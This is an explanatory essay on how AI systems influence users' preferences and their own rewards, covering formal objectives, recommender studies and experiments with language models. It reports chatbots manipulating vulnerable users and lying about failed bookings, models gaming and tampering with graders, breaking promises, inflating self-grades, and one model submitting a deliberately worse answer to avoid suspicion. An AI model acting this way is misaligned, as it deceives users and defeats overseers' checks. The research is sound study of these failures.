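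Suppose the player starts at θ = 0 and enjoys only delivering soups. A robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to block the plates until the player gives up, handles onions and comes to like them. Each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so a player who likes onions can enjoy the work more often. A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to prevent that taste by keeping the player away from onions altogether, even when using one would raise the team's score. If the player tries a single onion, θ rises to ½, and the player may then choose to spend more time on onions, which earn no reward under the initial function.

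### Giving every possible self a veto

ParetoUD permits influence, but only if it's an improvement by every standard the person could come to hold. A policy π is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total with θ judging every step. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one function and at least as good by all the rest. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is "individually rational" if nobody would do better by walking away.

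Taylor, for example, can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, so no policy is best for every version of Taylor. But all three, including the undecided Taylor, agree that staying undecided is worst. Both careers therefore pass the test, and the agent may encourage either. This method doesn't need to compare how strong each self's preferences are, whereas the real-time objective does so whenever it adds their ratings together.

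With Bob, only inaction passes, because his original function rates any exposure to the theories far below being left alone. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and they attribute this to inaction always passing the test. But the efficiency rule discards inaction whenever something better passes, as it does for Taylor, so the more precise cause is that better policies fail too easily. A policy fails if it is worse than inaction by the standards of even one state of mind that some policy could produce, including states that only manipulation could produce. A more capable agent could bring about more states of mind, so its policies would have more ways to fail, even if it never intended to bring any of those states about.

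The test can also be too permissive. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so he aims for three and drinks two. By his initial reward function, this raises his daily reward from −1 to 0. By his new function, drinking two units is worth −5, because he misses his new target and worries about it. Frightening him is still "unambiguously desirable" under ParetoUD, even though it leaves him less satisfied from then on. This is because the penalty for anxiety depends on his target, so each function includes the same penalty whether he drinks one unit or two, and two units are better than one by every function.

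### Weighing different selves

Philosophers studied choices that change the chooser long before reinforcement learning researchers did. Carroll and colleagues read Parfit as arguing that nobody can evaluate a life from outside time, because every evaluation comes from someone at a particular moment. Parfit's present-aim theory, which holds that a person's present aims guide rational action and gives no special weight to future aims, is close to Carroll and colleagues' initial objective. Others, including L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard, have argued that decisions that change the self have no rational basis.

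Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person facing a decision that could change their preferences should maximise a weighted average of the utilities of their different selves. None of the eight objectives does this. Suppose an agent did this for Bob, with weight w on his judgement as a conspiracy theorist and 1 − w on his original judgement. Showing him conspiracy theories would score 100w − 100(1 − w) per step, and leaving him alone would score −100w + 10(1 − w). The agent would convert him if w were above about 0.35. It would encourage Derek to write if the weight on the poet's judgement were below one half.

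Unlike ParetoUD, this gives an answer when the selves disagree, and the designer must state openly how much each self counts. Fixing the weights beforehand also prevents the agent from gaining by bringing a favoured self into existence. The agent could gain that way if each self's weight were its share of the person's life. Converting Bob on the first of ten steps would then give the conspiracy theorist 90% of the weight, and the plan would score 80 per step, compared with 10 for leaving him alone.

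The weights also mean little without a common scale for the ratings. If Bob the conspiracy theorist multiplied all his ratings by ten, his choices would stay the same, but the threshold for converting him would drop from about 0.35 to about 0.05. Carroll and colleagues also worry that a person who reassesses the weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans, and that it's unclear how to separate the weights from the utilities. For example, Bob's original hatred of the theories may already include his view of how much his ratings as a conspiracy theorist should count.

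### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, and try to say which influence is acceptable. They divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Their model also tracks a person's beliefs separately from their preferences. The system maximises an estimate of the person's true well-being, subject to five constraints:

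- Inner coherence limits how much conflict between the layers builds up over time.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events when they look back at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast preferences depart from those under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences do not grow, on average.
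- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to protect the person's future options when it is unsure what they want.

Because the model includes beliefs, it can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which none of the eight objectives can do. Showing Bob conspiracy theories would make his beliefs less accurate and so would violate epistemic integrity, but a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana.

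Other constraints inherit the problems of the objectives they resemble. Reflective endorsement uses the person's last state of mind as the judge, so a converted Bob would endorse his own conversion, and Derek might endorse nine unhappy years if the assistant stopped just before the end. Bounded influence is meant to limit such changes. At each time t, it compares the expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under the baseline π₀:

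d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]) ≤ δ_max.

Here d is a measure of distance, δ_max is the largest permitted gap, and a second limit applies to the sum of the gaps over time. But the constraint compares averages, so a system could meet it by tossing a coin and pushing a person hard towards one of two opposite political extremes, since this could leave the expected preference unchanged.

The five constraints imply that good influence is gradual, doesn't rest on falsehoods, reduces inner conflict, leaves options open and wins approval in the end. Many people would share this view, but some valuable changes don't fit it. Someone who leaves an oppressive community, for example, may change quickly and go through years of inner conflict. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their constraints are normative choices and that other sets are possible. They also accept that no intervention is the wrong baseline when a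 person's existing path involves harm, as with addiction. For an educational system, they suggest a comparison with a human tutor. They don't specify the distance measure, the limits or the baseline, and they don't test their framework on a system.

### Recommenders that shift tastes

Applying any of these standards requires a forecast of how a system will change people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to make such forecasts before deployment. They represented a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and an item of content as another list, x. The item's value to the user is the product uₜᵀx, which is high when the two lists match. Using records of what users saw and chose, they trained a neural network to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender.

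They then needed a standard for unwanted change. They used the preferences a user would have developed with a random recommender, as an approximation to having no recommender. For each policy they calculated

D = Σ E[uₜᵀxₜ − ũₜᵀxₜ],

where xₜ is the item the user chose, uₜ is the user's preference under the policy, and ũₜ is the preference under the random recommender. D is large if users value what they get only because the recommender has changed their tastes.

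In the simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single spot, and a myopic recommender did so to a lesser degree. Under a random recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. By the paper's measure, the long-term recommender was 35% worse than the myopic one, which was 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for shifting preferences. The penalised recommender still generated engagement.

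The ranking of the first two supports the prediction that a longer horizon can strengthen the incentive to influence people. The third's success is less surprising, since its training penalised the kind of shift being measured. All the users were simulated, with preferences that changed according to a model from economics, so the percentages are weak evidence of how large the effect would be on real people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence recommenders have in practice. Their penalty also applies to any departure from the random baseline, including a user's discovery of something worthwhile.

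### Chatbots that learn whom to target

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a company trains a chatbot directly on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, other language models played users talking to the latest version and rated its responses. Training then made responses with very good ratings more likely and those with very bad ratings less likely. The experiments used 128,000 opening prompts in four kinds of conversation, each one or two turns long.

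| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the behaviour and leave out its dangers |
| Booking | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A harmful choice that the user then enjoyed | To steer undecided users towards that choice |
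| Politics | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, but not all of them are reward-function influence. The therapy and politics users already wanted validation, so the chatbot was gaming a flawed reward. When it lied about a booking, it gave the user a false belief, which is input tampering. In the advice conversations, which come closest to the DR-MDP, the chatbot persuaded users to do something that improved their mood, and they then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up was unrealistic.

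In a further experiment, only some of the therapy users were "gameable", meaning they would give harmful encouragement a good rating. The background information described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while responding appropriately to the rest. Treating everyone alike can't earn the maximum reward here, because most users punish the response that the gameable ones reward. The result held even when the model wasn't told outright that certain users were gullible.

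This kind of targeting is hard to detect with average scores. If a chatbot behaves badly with 2% of users, at least 98% of a random sample of its conversations will look normal. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about success and learned to discourage users from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful responses, but the chatbot learned to behave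 badly from the borderline cases that remained.

They also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and often endorsed manipulating users for their own good. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate. But it suggests that a designer can't rely on a model's own account of whose interests it serves.

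Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, learned similar behaviour. The team tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not produce clearly more harm than with one or two steps. The experiments therefore show that a chatbot optimising over only a turn or two can learn to exploit differences between users, provided some users reward it for doing so, but they don't test the theorem that real-time reward favours influence when the horizon is long.

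## Do trained systems behave as these models predict?

The theorems about reward-function influence describe optimal policies, which a trained system may not follow. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward is a number in a learner's update rule, and that a system shaped by such updates need not want reward or even have a concept of it. If he is right, a proof that changing the reward function maximises reward is weak evidence that a trained system will change it.

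A learner in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld might deliver rocks hundreds of times without ever stepping on the diamond tile. An optimal policy would use the tile, but no update has strengthened that move in this learner. It delivers rocks because doing so earned reward before. The extra reward available through the tile doesn't affect the learner until it happens to step on the tile and then fetch the diamond.

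Trained agents sometimes learn to pursue something other than reward. In a well-known case, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. It learned to run right, and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. Nobody can yet reliably predict what an agent will pursue outside its training. Because the field lacks a principled account of this, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar environments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

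Turner's objection doesn't rule out tampering, since a learner can change the reward function by accident and updates can then reinforce that change. Training may also produce a system that models its reward and pursues it, a behavior researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses four cases to distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking.

| | Reasons about what will earn reward | Doesn't reason about reward |
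|---|---|---|
| Behaves in an unintended way | Writes the expected test answers into its code after concluding that this will score higher | Circles in a boat-racing game to collect points |
| Behaves as intended | Decides against writing in the answers because a grader would probably notice | Simply solves the coding task |

The theorems are most relevant to systems in the left-hand column. The well-behaved system is harder to detect because it would behave differently if it thought the grader wouldn't notice.

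### How training can select for reward-seeking

One reply to Turner is that training can favour systems that think about reward. Researchers have tried to work out when this happens, using ideas from population genetics. They treat attempts at a task like organisms and reward like offspring.

Suppose a model makes attempt i with probability pᵢ and gets reward rᵢ for it, and let r̄ be the average reward. A simple learning rule changes each probability by η pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄), where η sets the speed of learning. Let zᵢ be 1 if the attempt shows some trait, such as reasoning about the grader, and 0 otherwise. Summed over all attempts, the share that show the trait changes by

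η × Cov(z, r),

where Cov is the covariance. This is a form of the Price equation from population genetics. The trait spreads if attempts that show it earn more than average, even if the trait isn't the reason they do.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a small policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait with no role in the reward function became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. If none of the available actions showed the trait, it couldn't spread.

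Let p be the share of attempts with the trait, and d the extra reward they earn on average compared with the rest. The covariance is then p(1 − p)d, so the log-odds of the trait, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by about ηd per step. If ηd is 0.01, a trait takes about 460 steps to go from 1% to 50% of attempts, and about 1,380 steps if it starts at one in a million. On average, then, a trait that starts 10,000 times rarer takes only about three times as long to reach 50%. But a one-in-a-million behaviour has only about a 1% chance of occurring in 10,000 attempts, and training cannot reinforce it until it occurs. Turner's objection is strongest for behaviours like this, which may include most ways of rewriting a reward function.

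*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar equation for a language model. The equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, using only measurements from before reinforcement learning began. A companion equation for the reward, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

Reward-seeking may have an advantage over most learned habits because working out what the grader rewards can help with any graded task, while a trick for sorting lists, for example, helps only with sorting. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can dominate after sufficiently diverse training even if it starts out very improbable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection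 Decomposition for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Training in more environments could favor reward-seeking even if the total amount of training stays the same. Suppose that in every environment a local trick starts out 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking, and that each training step multiplies the weight of both successful approaches by 1.1. If 100 steps are split evenly among the environments, reward-seeking gains weight at every step, while each local trick gains weight only during the steps in its own environment. With one environment, the trick is still 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking after training. With two, it is about 9 times as likely. With four, reward-seeking is slightly more likely than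 the trick.

The calculation assumes that whatever the model learns about seeking reward in one environment carries over fully to the others, and a comment on *Physics of RL* points out that the argument depends on this. The commenter also suggests that reward-seeking may have another advantage: a model that reasons about reward, even badly at first, may find effective strategies faster. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motivations the reward function evaluates, so developers may be able to influence the result by shaping exploration.

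These replies are consistent with Turner's main point, since they concern when training produces reward-seekers and don't claim that it always does. The systems they describe also differ from the long-term maximisers in many of the theorems. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward in the current episode, and argues that several related motives are at least about as plausible. Like an agent with a short horizon, a system that cares only about the current episode gains from tampering only if the benefit arrives within that episode.

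### Measuring reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model behaves the same as a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so researchers can't identify it just by observing its behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about their graders and measured how much the models' behaviour changed.

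Simply telling a model what its grader likes doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a test. GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preferences as fact. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so that a model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

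Changing beliefs about the grader alone would still give an ambiguous result. If a model learns that the grader prefers a certain style of code and adopts that style, it may be assuming that users prefer it too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured one style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The final design therefore sets the grader against another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. In one copy of the model, the grader G prefers feature f and the other party D prefers its opposite. In a second copy, the preferences are the other way round. If R is the rate at which a copy shows feature f, the measure is

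Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − logit R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each version was trained to please.

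They then applied it to saved versions, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The features were harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The results for pairs of parties that didn't include the grader changed much less, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

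Another test put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it needed that tool for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

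The documents affected more than the beliefs they targeted. At the early checkpoint, both sets made the model break promises much less often than before, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. Comparing the two copies helps control for this effect, since both were trained on documents about honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the work, also reports a similar pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to regulators.

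In the promise test, the model went against its developers' wishes by breaking the promise, which it believed the grader rewarded. This is closest to reward gaming, because the model neither changed its grader nor fed it false information. It often did this knowingly, acknowledging the choice in its written reasoning. In another example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

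Training gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards also made it more sensitive to graders. The version Redwood Research had trained this way shifted towards the grader's preferred style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. Similar training changed another model, Kimi K2.5, much less.

These results contradict any claim that reinforcement learning never produces reward-seeking, but not Turner's claim that it doesn't necessarily do so. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried the same comparison on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to tell why, but the o3 result can't be assumed to hold for every model trained this way.

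Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. Some unnoticed difference between the documents could also favour one party. The method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification. This difference matters for tampering because the first would gain from controlling the grader, while the second might stop caring about the grader once it was safe from retraining.

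### Tampering by language models

Denison and colleagues ran an early direct test of tampering by language models in 2024. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model changed its reward, which is reward-function tampering in the strict sense, in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%). A baseline model without this training never did so in 100,000 trials, where the same rate would have produced about 137 cases. The earlier tasks had not rewarded editing that code, so the behaviour must have generalised from milder kinds of gaming. It was still rare, even though the experimenters had designed the training to encourage it.

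Developers have since found more elaborate behaviour in models they trained in the ordinary way. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This was gaming, since the model did not change the scoring code, but it clearly planned for the possibility that someone would check its work. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same agent software.

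In Højmark and colleagues' own evaluations, the o3 checkpoints also opened or searched for grading scripts in up to a third of samples. Reading a grading script doesn't change it, but it gives a model the information it would need to change it. The coding agents that replaced their timers, and the o3 model that replaced its evaluator in METR's test, did change the code that scored them. Those cases show that current models can tamper with a reward function, but there are fewer cases of tampering than of gaming, and we can't tell from them how often a model would tamper if gaming were not easier.

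A model may also think about its grader without writing anything about it. Anthropic examined training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 with a monitor that reads the model's internal activity. The monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Researchers also found that Claude Fable 5 represented easily hacked environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. When they suppressed its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than a written remark because it shows that the representation affects what the model does, but it doesn't show that the model wants reward.

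Smaller experiments show that behaviour can be a poor guide to a model's intentions. Çağatan and Zhao gave language models text versions of safety gridworlds without explaining the goals or rewards. In the tomato-watering task, where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.3 and a true score of 3.4. This is consistent with input tampering, but a model that doesn't know the goal may walk to the bucket without meaning to deceive. In another task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking seemed to accept shutdown, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

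Further training didn't fix these problems. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models directly on the observed reward, the gap between observed reward and true score widened. The models were competent enough at the start to find a strategy that earned fairly high reward, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one. Settling early can therefore keep a learner from finding the behaviour its designers want, just as it can keep a learner from finding a way to tamper that would increase its reward.

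Developers can penalise every hack that a monitor detects, but the model may then learn hacks that the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the model learn from detected hacks only in a separate set of parameters, and removing those parameters after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this prevented hacks, including some that the monitors couldn't detect, while the models still learned the task. A theorem about optimal policies would not suggest this remedy, because the remedy changes what the model keeps from its training rather than which policy earns the most reward.

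### Models that grade themselves

A model that grades its own work can control its reward without breaking into anything. Africa and Ting proved that manipulation is optimal when it is free and certain to succeed. To test this, they had each language model produce an answer y and a grade g between 0 and 1. If the reward is simply g, a nonsense answer with a grade of 1 gets a higher reward than a decent answer with an accurate grade below 1.

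Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news. In one condition, the grade the model gave itself was its reward. In another, the model graded itself but an external score determined the reward. In a third, the model didn't grade itself. Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of tying the reward to the model's self-grade.

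When Llama graded its own summaries, its self-assigned reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05. With external rewards instead, its true score was about 0.20. On film reviews, the self-assigned grades exceeded true performance by only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that a model has more to gain from inflating its grade when a task is ambiguous, because honest work is less likely to earn a high reward. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do a task and manipulate its score at the same time.

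The rule that reward equals grade never changed, so this was tampering with an input, one that the experimenters let the model control. The models need not have planned it. The training method makes both the answer and the grade more likely whenever the reward is above its recent average, so a model that happens to give itself a 1 becomes more likely to do so again, regardless of the answer. The result fits Turner's account of reward and the theorem equally well, since both predict this behaviour. The experiment used two small models and a simple manipulation, so it can't show whether a more capable model would inflate its grades on purpose.

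In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, answered questions, mostly about itself, and then chose a reward from 0 to 9 for each answer. Training reinforced the answer according to that number, but reinforced the choice of number only for being valid, so the model got no direct reward for choosing high numbers.

The same network wrote the answers and chose their rewards, so every update that changed its answers could also change the reward function. In the formal models' terms, the network's weights were the reward parameter. This is reward-function influence, but the experimenters had built it in, so the model didn't have to take any special action to cause it. Whether it counts as tampering depends on what the experimenters expected to remain stable.

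Zhong ran the training 60 times with the same prompts in the same order. Some models came to claim human-like feelings, others professed love for the universe, and some produced strings of hyphenated words. At least one learned to game the grader by describing its answer as a complete draft worthy of full marks. The runs should have ended up more alike if they had all been approaching one optimal policy. But Zhong calls this a toy project, and the claims about feelings came partly from models that answered "yes" to almost any question.

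### Capped rewards

Metoyer found that a cap on reward can fail to protect a system that is still learning, even though a system with little to gain from tampering might be expected to tamper only a little. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes a related idea for systems that already have unintended motives. If satisfying a motive such as reward-seeking takes few resources, developers could satisfy it, which would reduce what the system could gain by disempowering them.

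In Metoyer's tasks, an agent earns reward for relieving three needs in addition to its task reward. One action resets all three needs without advancing the task. On a simplified grid, the optimal policy uses this action once or twice and still reaches the goal.

Trained agents did much worse than this. Metoyer used PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, and counted a run as successful if the agent reached the goal in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

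| Task | Successful runs with the reset action | Successful runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2 of 80 | 71 of 80 |
| Find a key, open a door, pick up a ball | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The reset changes the need levels that the reward function reads, so Metoyer classifies it as input tampering. The agents kept choosing almost at random among seven actions rather than following a clever plan, so they would have pressed the reset about once every seven steps. The easy reward seems to have kept them from learning the task.

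The reward function favoured success. An episode that misses the goal earns at most the cap of 0.75, however the agent uses the reset. Metoyer examined 200 layouts of each task and found that, in the settings with a reset action, every layout had a successful route that earned at least 1.46. This calculation assumes an agent that can see the whole layout. The trained agents saw only a small area around them, but they usually succeeded when the reset wasn't available.

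When needs grew quickly, some agents without the reset failed in a different way. They learned to drop the key and pick it up again repeatedly, because each pickup relieved one need. This reward gaming scored poorly even on the reward they were trained on, because their other needs kept growing. Their average discounted return was about −0.94, and they did not beat the best successful route on any of the 200 layouts.

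A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored successful learning in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. The smaller penalty is just below the level at which the optimal policy on the simplified grid would stop using the reset. Leaving out the rewards for needs also helped. In one comparison, 11 of 20 agents succeeded with the task reward alone, but only 1 of 20 did when they also had the needs and the reset action. The reset added so little to the best possible return that a designer who looked only at the optimal policy would have judged it almost harmless.
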